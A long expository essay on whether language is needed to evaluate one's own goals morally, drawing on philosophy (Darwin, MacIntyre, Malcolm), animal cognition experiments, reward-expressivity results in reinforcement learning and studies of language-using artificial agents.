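# Language and the moral evaluation of one's own goals

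## The question and the distinctions it needs

People pursue goals, and they also judge them. Someone who wants revenge may decide that it is not worth the trouble, or that it would be wrong. Much of this judging happens in words, aloud to a friend or silently to oneself, and philosophers have long suspected that the words contribute to the judging. Whether an agent needs language to judge its own goals, or merely finds it useful, is a question for philosophy, psychology and the study of animal behaviour. Charles Darwin gave an early description of the ability to make such judgments in *The Descent of Man* (1874). He wrote that a moral being can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. He saw no reason to think that any other animal could do this, so he declined to call a dog moral for pulling a child out of the water.

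Suppose an employee wants a promotion. Her firm has lost a client because of an error, and her manager suspects a colleague who she knows is innocent. If she keeps quiet, he will take the blame and she will get the promotion. Her situation involves five abilities that are easy to confuse.

She *acts for a goal* if what she does depends on what she learns about the outcome and the means. For example, she volunteers for a difficult project to impress the manager, but when she hears that the manager cares only about sales, she drops the project and rings customers. Rats can do this much. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a standard kind of test, in which experimenters move the water in a maze to a new place. A rat that stops running to the old place after only a little training gives evidence of a goal, while one that keeps running there may simply have a habit.

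She *represents the goal* if she holds it in some form that stands for the outcome, such as an image of herself in the new office or the sentence "I want to run this department". Abel and Ho treat every goal as a representation, but not everyone thinks that purposeful behaviour needs one. Österman's *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human* sets out the view of the philosopher Norman Malcolm, who discussed a cat watching a mouse hole. People naturally say that the cat believes a mouse may come out. For Malcolm, saying this only places the watching in a larger pattern of mouse-seeking, and no separate belief produces the behaviour. If he is right, the cat has nothing inside it that it could inspect.

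She *evaluates the goal* if she considers whether the promotion is worth having. It would bring more money, but also longer hours and a boss she dislikes. She may well decide against it without thinking about morality at all.

She *evaluates it morally* if she considers whether getting the promotion this way would be wrong, however much she wants it. The promotion itself is harmless, so strictly she has to judge a goal she would adopt to get it, which is for the manager to keep suspecting the wrong person.

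Finally, she can *criticise the standard*. Suppose everyone at the firm accepts the rule that people look after themselves. She does nothing wrong by that rule, but she may still doubt that the rule is decent.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, quoted in Humanum Review's *I Am My Animal Body*, points out that nobody can reflect on reasons for action without already having some. In at least this respect, evaluation comes after action. Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that even if a reason for believing something must consist of concepts, which a thinker can take apart and recombine in other contexts, it does not follow that a reason for acting must. So an argument that evaluation needs language leaves open whether creatures without language have goals and reasons.

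### The argument in four premises

One can put the case for language like this:

1. To evaluate a goal, an agent must make the goal an object of thought.
2. Language supplies the representation that this requires.
3. The evaluation is moral only if the standard is more than another of the agent's wants.
4. Agents learn such standards from others, yet they can criticise what they have learned.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that evaluating goals depends on language. Premises 3 and 4 add what is special about moral evaluation. They also give a separate reason that language matters, which is that people pass on their standards largely by talking.

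The blog post *Reflection, language and animals* (2013) contains a case that tests premise 1. Its author imagines hesitating between two courses of action, picturing how each would go, and then choosing the one that had at first appealed less. The post counts this as reflection, though it involves no words. A defender of the premise can accept the case and still call it a comparison of outcomes. The employee might picture the new office, then her colleague clearing his desk, and no longer want the promotion. She has replaced one goal with another without having to think about her own wanting. The post anticipates a similar reply from sceptics, who will want evidence that an animal recognises its desires as desires and judges them against general principles.

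Most of the dispute is about premise 2. MacIntyre holds that people need language, and the ability to use it in many different ways, to evaluate their reasons and distance themselves from their present desires. The blog's author finds no specific argument for this in MacIntyre's book and suggests that reflecting may instead be like comparing a picture of the desire with a picture of the rule to see whether they fit. A reader commented that a picture amounts to thinking only if the thinker understands it. That seems right, and it is a serious difficulty for the suggestion, because a picture of a man taking the blame looks the same whether or not he deserves it, and whether or not any rule forbids it. Something has to fix what the picture means, but whether it must be a sentence remains open. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that only a sentence can make one thought the object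 of another.

The blog's author later moved some way towards MacIntyre. On this view, reflection may be a dialogue with oneself, which people learn by first giving reasons to others and asking for theirs. Unlike the claim about pictures, this one concerns how people come to reflect, and it would allow a practised adult to do some reflecting without words.

Premise 3 excludes much ordinary self-control. If the employee speaks up only because she dreads a scene with her colleague, she has weighed one want against another. In *Language and Morality*, a thesis on how the two evolved together, Poulshock (2006) uses "morality" for the ways people class behaviour as good or bad when doing so implies a "must" or an "ought". Darwin thought the "ought" added rather little to a want. On his account, conscience is the discomfort a creature feels when it remembers giving in to a brief impulse, such as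 hunger, against a social instinct that is always present. Its regard for the opinion of others sharpens the discomfort. The standard is therefore another instinct, one that lasts longer than the impulse.

How long a desire lasts seems to be the wrong basis for judging it. Darwin conceded that the wish for another man's property is about as persistent as any desire, though he thought the feeling of possessing it is usually weaker than the desire. He also described a man without sympathy, whose harmful desires are strong when he acts and whose social instincts do not overcome them even when he looks back. Darwin called this man essentially bad. The man has done nothing wrong by the standard of his own desires, so Darwin must be judging him by something else, although it might be only what everyone else wants.

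Premise 4 is relevant here. Darwin thought that once people could speak, common opinion about how each member of the community ought to act became the main guide to conduct. Yet he also thought that a person who reasons clearly enough to weigh the judgements of others might declare, "I am the supreme judge of my own conduct". His example of duelling shows how far a person's own judgement can differ from common opinion. People once insisted that an insulted gentleman ought to fight, and men who refused out of fear suffered agonies of shame. Anyone who condemned duelling at that time had learned right and wrong from people who approved of it, and it is not obvious what standard he used to judge it.

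Darwin supports only part of the argument. In his account, the comparison depends on images. He supposed that a swallow that abandons its young to migrate would feel remorse if it had the mental activity to keep picturing them dying of cold and hunger. Language plays a separate role by letting a community express its wishes. So even if premise 2 is false, language could still matter to moral evaluation because it supplies the standards.

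### Three claims of different strength

"Supplies" in premise 2 can mean that only language can do the job, that language has to come first, or that language does the job best. Different evidence counts against each of these claims.

The *strong claim* is that no agent without language can evaluate its own goals. One clear counterexample would refute it, but a clear one is hard to establish. Suppose a stroke destroys the employee's language, and she then goes to the manager, shakes her head at the colleague's name on the file, and gives up a promotion she visibly still wants. To count this as a counterexample, an observer would have to rule out that she acted from a rush of pity, or from a habit of honesty that involved no thought about her goal.

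The *developmental claim* is that language is needed to acquire the ability, though not for each use of it. The stroke patient does not count against this claim, because she had decades of language before she lost it. But if a deaf adult whom nobody had ever taught to sign or speak gave up an advantage because he judged it wrong to take, both the developmental claim and the strong claim would be false.

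People often cite Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, in support of a claim like this. Gleitman and Papafragou (2005), in *Language and Thought*, recount her report that recognising the sign for "water" set off thoughts that had until then been utterly absent. It is hard to know how much weight to give this report, because Keller was using language to describe a state that, if she described it correctly, contained no thoughts to remember. She also did not report specifically on judging her goals.

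The *weak claim* is that language makes the evaluation easier, more precise or more frequent, but that an agent can manage without it. A single case cannot settle this claim, so testing it requires comparing performance. Experimenters can block inner speech by having people repeat a word, a technique called articulatory suppression. If people judged their own plans just as quickly, precisely and often while repeating "the, the, the" as while tapping a foot, then inner speech would not be helping them, though talking to a friend or writing things down still might.

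These claims exclude each other for any one ability, but a person can consistently hold different ones about different abilities. The claim that acting for a goal requires language is untenable, given the evidence from rats. It is much easier to believe that criticising a standard requires language, since people usually encounter a rule such as "people look after themselves" in words.

### What counts as language

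*Public language* is a shared spoken, signed or written language, such as English or British Sign Language. *Inner speech* is silent talking to oneself. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt had volunteers wear headphones through the day and note what was passing through their minds whenever they heard a bleep. All of his ordinary subjects reported some inner speech, in anywhere from 7 to 80 percent of the sampled moments, and most reported it in more than half. The samples were small, and some subjects may have reported words because they assumed that thought must come in words. Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether the silent sentences are the thinking or a commentary on it.

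Some cognitive scientists suppose that the brain also computes in a *language of thought*, an innate code with a sentence-like structure. If this code counted as language, every creature that thinks in it would have language, and the strong claim would be nearly empty. The strong claim is interesting only as a claim about public language and the inner speech that people derive from it. But critics of premise 2 can still appeal to the supposed code, since a brain that already has something like sentences might represent its goals before it learns a word.

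A *symbol*, in the broad sense, is anything that stands for something else by training or convention, such as a plastic token that an ape has learned to exchange for a banana. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, in *Why a Brain Capable of Language Evolved Only Once*, uses the word more narrowly. His symbols refer to things and also to their own relations with other symbols, and he finds that animals that may learn names show little ability to use such a system. He bases this on the philosopher C. S. Peirce's classification, in which an icon resembles its object, an index has a physical or temporal link to it, and a symbol is connected to it only by convention. According to Closer to Truth's *Deacon's Symbolic Communication Human Consciousness*, Deacon credits symbolic thought with the emergence of ethical norms, among other things. The broad sense is more useful for sorting experiments, because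 it lets one test whether a stand-in improves an animal's choices without first deciding whether the animal has anything like a language.

The well-known "moral grammar" theory of John Mikhail and Marc Hauser falls outside the question. It is a comparison between the unconscious principles behind moral judgement and those behind language, and it doesn't include the claim that speaking enables reflection. Kürthy (2019) defends a version of the theory in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*.

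### What language might do for thought

If language contributes to the evaluation of goals, it could do so by carrying knowledge between people, by training the mind, or by being the medium in which some thoughts occur.

Few people would dispute the first of these roles. Nobody comes up with the concept of an electron alone, and the employee very probably learned the concept of a scapegoat from other people's talk too. That doesn't mean she needs the word each time she has the thought.

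In training, language changes how a mind works as well as what it contains. Speakers of Yucatec, a Mayan language whose grammar treats many nouns the way English treats "mud", are more likely than English speakers to group objects by material rather than shape. Researchers in the tradition of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky have found that young children solving problems talk to themselves more when the task is harder, and that those who talk most tend to do better. This correlation may partly reflect which children try hardest. Even a proven effect on children would not establish that adults think in words.

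The philosopher Andy Clark has defended an intermediate position, on which language is a tool. When the employee writes down what she would gain and what her colleague would lose, she can see both at once without having to remember them. She could have had each thought without putting it into words, but she might not have been able to keep them all in mind long enough to reach a verdict.

Language is the *medium* of a thought when the sentence is part of the thinking and doesn't just report a separate thought. Donald Davidson and some other philosophers have argued that all thought depends on language. Most cognitive scientists reject this, partly because apes track alliances and seem to plan accordingly. It is more plausible that a few kinds of thinking need sentences or other written signs. Exact long division is a good candidate. The philosopher Keith Frankish has proposed another, which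 is closer to the employee's case. A person forms a sentence in inner speech, accepts it, and from then on holds herself to it. "I won't do this to him" would then be a commitment she makes by saying it to herself, and it would not have existed earlier as a wordless thought.

These roles support different claims. If language only carries knowledge or trains the mind, it supports at most the developmental claim, and if it is a tool, at most the weak one. The finding that the brain areas for language and for reasoning differ is evidence against language as a general medium of thought, but it has no bearing on how people first acquired their concepts. The strong claim requires language to be the medium of evaluation for any agent, not just for humans. Humans might evaluate their goals in sentences because of how human minds happen to be built, and some other agent might use a different medium.

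## What it takes to represent a goal

It is hard to tell by watching whether a rat that presses a lever for food wants the food or is only following a habit. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a test that separates the two. Moving the water in a maze changes where the outcome is, whereas their test changes how much the animal wants it. Researchers call the method *outcome devaluation*, and it has three steps:

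1. *Training.* Rats learn that pressing a lever produces one kind of food. A second kind arrives now and then whatever they do.
2. *Devaluation.* Away from the lever, the experimenters make the rats ill after they eat one of the foods, so that they come to dislike it. For some rats this is the food they worked for, and for others it is the free food.
3. *Test.* The rats go back to the lever, which no longer produces anything, and the experimenters count how often they press.

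Rats that had come to dislike the food they worked for pressed a lever less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so the illness alone cannot explain the difference. No rat had pressed the lever and received food it already disliked. The rats had learned at different times that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad, and they pressed less because they combined the two.

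The test works only if the lever produces nothing. If the disliked food arrived after each press, it would punish pressing directly, and even a pure habit would weaken. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports that in the test without food, rats that disliked the food pressed as often as rats that still liked it, although they went less often to the place where it usually arrived. Their pressing no longer depended on whether they liked the food. When the lever produced the food again, the rats that had received only saline before the test did press less.

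Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice worked for one flavour of a nutritional drink. They had 45 minutes' access to that flavour before one test and to a different flavour before another. After limited training, they pressed less when they had just had the flavour they had worked for. They had drunk about as much of the other flavour, so reduced hunger alone does not explain the result.

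These results are hard to reconcile with Malcolm's view that ascribing a belief to an animal only places its behaviour in a larger pattern. Even if he describes the rat's behaviour as a more complicated pattern of food-seeking, something in the rat must connect what it learned at the lever with what it learned when it was ill, because it presses less before anything bad has happened at the lever.

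The test does not show what that something is. The rat might have an image of the food, a memory of its taste, or just a link between pressing and that food. The rat need not be able to think about whatever it has.

The rat doesn't evaluate its goal either. It stopped wanting the food because the experimenters made it unpleasant. It did not have to consider whether the food was worth wanting, or have a *second-order desire*, a desire about its own desires. In some versions of the test, the rat even has to eat the food to find out that it has lost value. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then tested them when they were no longer hungry. They pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets when full. In contrast, someone can tell the employee who wants a promotion that the new job is dull. Language gives her a real advantage, but so far only in getting information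 about the goal.

### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho argue that people who study goals should separate a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. The form is whatever the agent uses to represent the goal, such as a set of numbers, a logical formula or a program. The meaning, on the account they develop most fully, is a ranking of policies, which are complete rules for what to do in each situation. Two goals have the same meaning if they rank the policies in the same order, even if their forms are completely different. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because doubling every reward would leave the ranking unchanged.

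Someone who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. Abel and Ho use this example to show that a goal's form matters even when its meaning hardly changes. The second goal is easier to start planning from, because one can think of a single dish instead of all the restaurants to avoid. (The two goals are not quite equivalent, since skipping dinner serves only the first.) A sentence might likewise put a goal the agent already has into a form that is easier to work with, which would support the weak claim.

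Restating a goal in a different form can also change its meaning by accident. Suppose a runner who hopes to finish a marathon in under four hours sets herself the daily goal of beating yesterday's time. If she gets credit for every improvement and loses none for slowing down, she earns the most credit by alternating slow and fast days indefinitely. The daily goal serves the original one only if she also loses credit for slowing down.

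Abel and Ho think that goals must have a form of their own, separate from behaviour, because goals combine in a way that behaviours do not. They illustrate this with a rat and three pieces of cheese. In one situation, the rat wants a big piece and a small blue piece, so it makes a detour to collect the blue one. In the other, it wants the big piece and a small pink piece, which requires a different detour. Averaging the two routes could send the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route.

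An agent that had only a stock of routes could not do this. So an agent that combines goals must have them in a form its planning can use, even before anyone evaluates them. This gives premise 1 only a little support, because a satnav can combine "avoid tolls" with "arrive by six" without thinking about either.

### A goal that one number per step cannot express

A common way to give an artificial agent a goal is to assign a number, called a *reward*, to each thing it might do in each situation. The agent then learns to maximise its total reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed, in his *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising expected total reward. If he is right, an agent could in principle represent any goal without anything like a sentence.

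A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the present step, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that such rewards cannot express every goal. They considered goals that divide the possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In some environments, for some of these goals, no Markov reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one.

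Suppose a clerk sees two people, one after the other, who have both missed the same deadline. He can help or turn away each one. He thinks it would be fair to help both or neither, but unfair to help only one.

Let *a* be the reward for helping the first person and *b* the reward for turning that person away. Let *c* and *d* be the corresponding rewards for the second person. Later rewards may count for less, so multiply *c* and *d* by a discount factor γ. The four policies then have these values:

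| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Help both | Yes | *a* + γ*c* |
| Help neither | Yes | *b* + γ*d* |
| Help only the first | No | *a* + γ*d* |
| Help only the second | No | *b* + γ*c* |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to

(*a* + γ*c*) + (*b* + γ*d*) = *a* + *b* + γ(*c* + *d*).

The values of the two unacceptable policies add up to

(*a* + γ*d*) + (*b* + γ*c*) = *a* + *b* + γ(*c* + *d*).

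If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger. But the sums are equal whatever the numbers are, so no reward can produce the clerk's ranking. For example, if helping someone earns 1, turning someone away earns 0, and there is no discount, then helping both people is worth 2, helping only one is worth 1, and helping neither is worth 0. A clerk who helps only one person would score higher than one who turns both away, although only the second has been fair.

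Whether he should help the second person depends on what he did for the first, and a Markov reward doesn't take that into account. The example in the 2021 proof is the reverse of this one, because the agent must choose each of two actions exactly once. Abel and colleagues also describe an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it never changes direction. No Markov reward can express that task either.

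Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions, and checked which sets some reward could express. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. The more the policies in a set differed from each other, the fewer sets a reward could express.

The theorem shows only that some finite environments contain a goal that no Markov reward can express, though Abel and Ho restate it informally as though all of them did. If the clerk saw just one person, he would have two policies, and a reward could favour either one or treat them as equal.

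Giving the agent a memory also avoids the difficulty. If "the second person, when I have helped the first" and "the second person, when I have turned the first away" count as different situations, a reward can favour treating the second person like the first. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that rewards could depend on history, but doubt that learning such rewards is reasonable in general, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

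Another option is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) considers agents that must reach a minimum total on each of several rewards. The clerk needs only two. One reward gives +1 for helping the first person and −1 for helping the second, and the other does the opposite. Ignoring the discount, he must total at least 0 on each. Both totals are 0 if he helps both people or neither, but if he helps only one, one total is −1 and the policy fails. Miura proved that this method can pick out any set of acceptable policies, as long as the policies involve no randomness and no acceptable policy leads to the same behaviour as an unacceptable one.

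Miura notes that goals like the clerk's can be seen as violating the independence axiom of decision theory, which holds roughly that a choice between two options should not depend on what they have in common. Helping the second person looks better than turning them away if the clerk has helped the first, and worse if he hasn't. His choices are still consistent if unequal treatment is itself a bad outcome, because the options he compares then differ between the two cases. Representing the goal therefore includes deciding what counts as part of the outcome, which assigning a single number to each step does not do.

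### Structure without sentences

The sentence "help both or neither" states the clerk's goal in four words, but other representations with enough structure can express it too. In temporal logic, a notation for what happens before, after or until something else, one can write that he helps the second person if and only if he helped the first. A short program could record what he did at the first meeting and compare it with what he does at the second.

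Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, used programs to represent goals that people had made up. They showed people a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects, and asked them to invent a game for one player. The researchers translated 98 of the games into programs by hand. Each program scores a record of what a player did. Because it contains terms such as "until" and "then", the score can depend on the order of events. For example, a game might require the player to hold a ball, throw it, and have it come to rest in a bin.

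The translations showed that people reused a few structures often but also invented unusual ones. The researchers counted 126 different structures in the programs. The five most common accounted for nearly half of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. People's goals also drew on what they knew about objects. Their games often involved throwing balls or stacking blocks, and a few involved throwing blocks, but none involved stacking balls.

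Davidson and Todd's group also built a model that generated new games by changing and recombining programs. A hundred people rated some of its games alongside real ones without knowing which was which. They rated generated games about the same as real games of a similar type on all seven measures, including how fun and how human-like the games seemed. Games of types that no participant had invented did worse on several measures, and their parts did not always fit together, so sensible parts can still make a poor goal.

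The study shows that a program can capture much of what people say when they describe a goal. It doesn't show that people have programs in their heads, because the participants described their games in ordinary language and the researchers wrote the programs afterwards. The idea of a language of thought partly inspired the program language, and someone who believes in such a code could take the programs as a sketch of how it represents goals. But the participants already spoke a language, so the study cannot show whether they would have come up with the same goals without one.

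To represent the clerk's goal, an agent has to relate what happens at one moment to what happens at another. A sentence can do this, but so can a program, a logical formula, or even a pair of rewards with minimums. A defender of premise 2 therefore cannot argue that only public language has the structure that complex goals require. Animals may still lack that structure. Outcome devaluation requires only that a rat connect an action with a food and the food with its present value, though planning by apes and ravens may require more.

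Being able to represent a moral goal does not by itself give an agent any view about that goal. The clerk could follow "help both or neither" for years without asking whether fairness matters that much, or whether he should help everyone instead.

### Language in artificial agents

Artificial agents provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers can add language to an agent and see what changes. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) reviews early work on agents that set their own goals, usually because something is new to them or they are getting better at it. Without language, most of these agents had very concrete goals, such as making what they saw match a target image, and tended to choose goals that resembled what they had already experienced.

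Language helped with both limitations. Agents that received instructions in words could pursue abstract goals such as sorting objects by size. They could also recombine what they had learned. An agent that had practised grasping blue objects and putting green ones on a table could grasp green objects without further training. In IMAGINE, a system introduced in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), after each attempt a simulated partner described what the agent had done. The agent stored these descriptions as goals, combined parts of them into descriptions of things it had never done, and practised those too. According to Colas and colleagues, this made it explore objects more systematically and cope better with new instructions.

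It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from language itself. Some of it may have come from having parts to recombine, which a code without words could also provide. But the partner's descriptions drew attention to objects and their properties, and the agent's new goals reflected this emphasis. People get the same benefit from a shared language on a larger scale. The improvement was in the supply of goals, and it has little bearing on whether the agents could judge a goal to be bad.

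With a language model, researchers can state the goal in a sentence from the start. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, by asking it to reach a goal square in a series of text mazes. The researchers compared each move with the best available one. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. This suggests that its moves depended on the task rather than on a familiar layout.

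Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. The maps were blurry but usually showed the model and its goal near their true positions. On average across the mazes, about 58 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many errors might therefore come from a poor representation of the maze rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. The researchers did not establish that these representations cause the model's moves. Altering the internal activity at a single layer did not change the moves. Altering every layer at once did, but only at certain positions in the text.

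In one set of mazes, the researchers included a key but no door. The model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of its attempts, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, stating the goal clearly was not enough to make the model ignore an irrelevant association.

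## Representing outcomes that have not happened

### Pointing to less to get more

Chimpanzees can also know what a task requires and still choose wrongly. In *Responses to quantity*, Boysen and Berntson (1995) tested two chimpanzees that had already learned to match Arabic numerals with quantities. One chimpanzee pointed to one of two dishes holding different numbers of sweets, from one to six. The other chimpanzee got that dish and the chooser got the remaining one, so the chooser did best by pointing to the smaller amount. Both chimpanzees tended to point to the larger amount and ended up with less.

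The experimenters then put numerals in the dishes instead of sweets. A chimpanzee that pointed to "1" rather than "4" received four sweets. The choosing animal picked the smaller number straight away. This suggests that the chimpanzees had already learned the rule from the trials with sweets but could not follow it with sweets in front of them.

Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996), in *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, repeated the experiment with five chimpanzees but removed the chosen sweets, so feelings about a partner could not explain the results. According to Murray, Kralik and Wise (2005), in *Learning to inhibit prepotent responses*, all five animals were still choosing the larger amount after 400 trials. When numerals replaced the sweets, all five immediately switched to the smaller amount.

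Young children have the same difficulty. In 2005 the psychologists Stephanie Carlson, Angela Davis and Jamie Leach asked three-year-olds to point to two sweets to receive five. Other three-year-olds chose between stand-ins for the two amounts: piles of rocks, sets of dots, or a mouse and an elephant. The children did better the less the stand-ins resembled the sweets, and the mouse and elephant helped a good deal. All the children could talk and had been told the rule, but understanding it was not enough to make them follow it.

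Tokens can help monkeys as numerals helped the chimpanzees. In 2011 the primatologists Elsa Addessi and Sabrina Rossi reported that capuchins did better at this kind of task when they chose between tokens rather than food. Tokens don't help with every temptation, though. A year later Theodore Evans, Addessi and colleagues tested whether capuchins and chimpanzees would wait longer for a larger reward if it came in tokens, and found that they did not when the quantity was conspicuous.

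Some animals learn to choose the smaller amount without any symbols. Murray and colleagues offered six rhesus monkeys a choice between one and four half-peanuts, 20 times a day. In the first session the monkeys chose the smaller amount on only 11 percent of trials. All six reached 90 percent over five days, after an average of 1,087 trials. The fastest needed about 340 and the slowest more than 2,700. The monkeys might have been responding to unintended cues from the experimenter, so a second experimenter retested them. Five reached 90 percent again after an average of 50 trials, and the sixth got 83 percent right. Many earlier studies had stopped after a few hundred trials, so some of the species that failed in them might have succeeded with more practice.

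Murray and colleagues suggest that each time a monkey pointed to four pieces and received one, the sight of four became a little less attractive, and that the sight of one became more attractive in the same way. If so, the monkeys were no longer resisting temptation by the end, because a thousand trials of training had removed it. The numerals removed the chimpanzees' temptation immediately, without changing how the chimpanzees felt about sweets.

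It is unclear whether numerals help because they stand for quantities or because they are not food. In *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task*, Vlamings, Uher and Call (2006) tested 18 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. The apes could see the raisins in half the trials. In the other half, coloured lids covered the dishes, and the apes had learned which colour went with which amount. Some individuals of every species solved the task, and the apes did better with the lids. But the lids both hid the raisins and stood for them, so this result doesn't show which effect helped. An earlier experiment with cotton-top tamarins, which Vlamings and colleagues describe, partly separates the two. The tamarins did no better when the experimenter closed her hands over the food, presumably because they remembered where the larger amount was. They improved when they chose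 between colours instead, but only if choosing the colour for the larger amount earned them nothing.

So an animal can learn to choose less in order to get more without symbols, but symbols can save it hundreds of trials. The weak claim describes this kind of help, although these symbols are far from a language. Chimpanzees and capuchins have learned to compare single tokens that stand for different quantities, but only a few individuals could add up several tokens of different kinds. The numerals helped the chimpanzees get as many sweets as possible, which was their goal throughout, but gave them no reason to evaluate that goal.

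### Several possible futures

Suppose the employee tells her manager that her colleague is innocent. He might believe her, or he might think she is covering for a friend. If she is sensible, she will prepare for both.

In 2016 the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested whether chimpanzees, orangutans and young children prepare for two mutually exclusive outcomes. They dropped a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, so it could come out of either of two exits. To be sure of catching it, a participant had to hold a hand under each exit. The apes typically covered only one, as did most two-year-olds. Most four-year-olds covered both from the first trial.

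An animal that covers only one exit may still have understood that the reward could come out of either. It may not have thought of using both hands, or it may have been content to win half the time. The philosopher Brian Leahy and the psychologist Susan Carey offered a deeper explanation in 2020. A mind can simulate one outcome, such as the reward coming out on the left, and treat it as what will happen, in which case it has no reason to cover the other exit. Or it can mark that outcome as merely possible, which leaves room for the reward to come out on the right.

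A task with three cups can distinguish children who represent several outcomes as possible from those who imagine one outcome and take it for a fact. An experimenter hides one reward in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups, without showing which. A child who knows that the second reward could be in either cup of the pair will always choose the single cup, because it is certain to hold a reward. A child who imagines the second reward in the left cup of the pair, and takes this for a fact, will believe that two cups hold a reward. She has no reason to prefer either, so she will choose the single cup only half the time. A child who guesses at random will choose it a third of the time. Three-year-olds often choose a cup from the pair, although they have seen enough to know that the single cup holds a reward.

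Engelmann et al. (2022) gave 16 chimpanzees three tasks. In the simplest, food was in one of two cups, and the chimpanzees learned that one cup was empty. They chose the other cup more often than chance. With three cups, they did no better than chance. The hardest task had four cups in two pairs, with one reward in each pair. Once the chimpanzees knew that one cup was empty, they could be certain that its partner held a reward, and they chose the partner more often than in a control condition.

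A chimpanzee could find food hidden in one of two cups without considering both possibilities at once. It might imagine the food in one cup, learn that the cup is empty, and then imagine it in the other. This would not require the deduction "it's in this one or that one, it isn't in this one, so it's in that one". Engelmann et al. conclude that the results fit best with explanations that do not involve deduction.

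Chimpanzees did better in a later experiment. In 2023 Jan Engelmann and colleagues gave each animal two pieces of food that it could keep only by protecting them from a human competitor. The chimpanzees protected both pieces significantly more often when they could not tell which one the competitor would try to steal than when they could. They may have done better here because competition over food is easier for them to understand than a plastic tube.

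The result is good evidence that chimpanzees prepare differently for an uncertain future, but weaker evidence that they represent outcomes as merely possible. A chimpanzee could protect both pieces because it thinks both are about to disappear, without grasping that the competitor will take only one. The experiment would be more informative if protecting both pieces had a drawback that outweighed the benefit unless the chimpanzee was uncertain.

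In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Engelmann and colleagues reported that chimpanzees kept their first belief about where food was when the evidence for another place was weaker, and gave it up when that evidence was stronger. An animal that changes its mind in this way keeps some record of how good its evidence is, but it could do so while holding only one belief at a time about where the food is.

If marking something as possible is difficult, a word for it might help. Children say "maybe" and "can" well before they cover both exits of the tube, so having such words is not enough. They take longer to distinguish reliably between "might" and "must". This timing fits the idea that learning these words gives children the concept of possibility, but they may instead need the concept before they can master the words. To find out which, researchers would have to teach the words to some children and not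 to others, then give them all the tube. If chimpanzees really represent the competitor's two options as alternatives, at least a simple version of the concept does not require the words.

The employee may not always need the concept of possibility either. She can compare speaking up with keeping quiet by picturing one and then the other, without labelling them as possible. But when the outcome also depends on how her manager reacts, she needs more than this, because she has to choose one action that will do reasonably well whatever the reaction.

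### Acting now for later

In 2006 the psychologists Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested whether bonobos and orangutans can prepare for a distant future. They first taught the apes to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. Later the apes could see the apparatus but not reach it. Before they had to leave the room, they could take tools with them to bring back an hour later. The apes often took a suitable tool and brought it back, and some did so after a whole night.

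In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a stone. They then took the box away and offered the birds a tray that held the stone and some useless objects. The ravens usually chose the stone, although the box did not return for 15 minutes. They also chose well when the delay was 17 hours, and when the useful object was a token they could exchange for food.

The ravens seem to have pictured the box coming back, but critics pointed out that the stone had earned them food many times in training, so it may simply have become valuable to them. In 2018 the ethologist Johan Lind simulated a learner that only forms associations and has no representation of the future. It came to prefer the tool much as the apes and ravens had. The animals' choices are therefore not enough to rule out associative learning, though the simulation does not show that they learned this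 way.

A better test would require an animal to do something for the future that has never earned it a reward. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues came close to this with scrub jays. The jays spent some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they did not. When the experimenters unexpectedly gave them food to store one evening, the jays put more of it in the room without breakfast. They had never had the chance to store food there, so past reward for doing so cannot explain the choice. Still, jays naturally store food, and they may have a specialised tendency to hide it in places where they have gone hungry.

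Even on the most generous reading, these animals at most plan how to get something they will want. The jay provides for tomorrow's hunger but gives no sign of wondering whether tomorrow's desires will be good ones. A person does wonder this when she doubts that a promotion will still please her in five years.

### The same outcome under two descriptions

A picture of the employee in her new office does not show how she got there, so to take the deceit into account she has to think of the promotion as one gained by deceit. A *frame* is a description that emphasizes some features of an option over others. Frames can mislead as well as inform, and people use euphemisms to hide the worst features of what they do.

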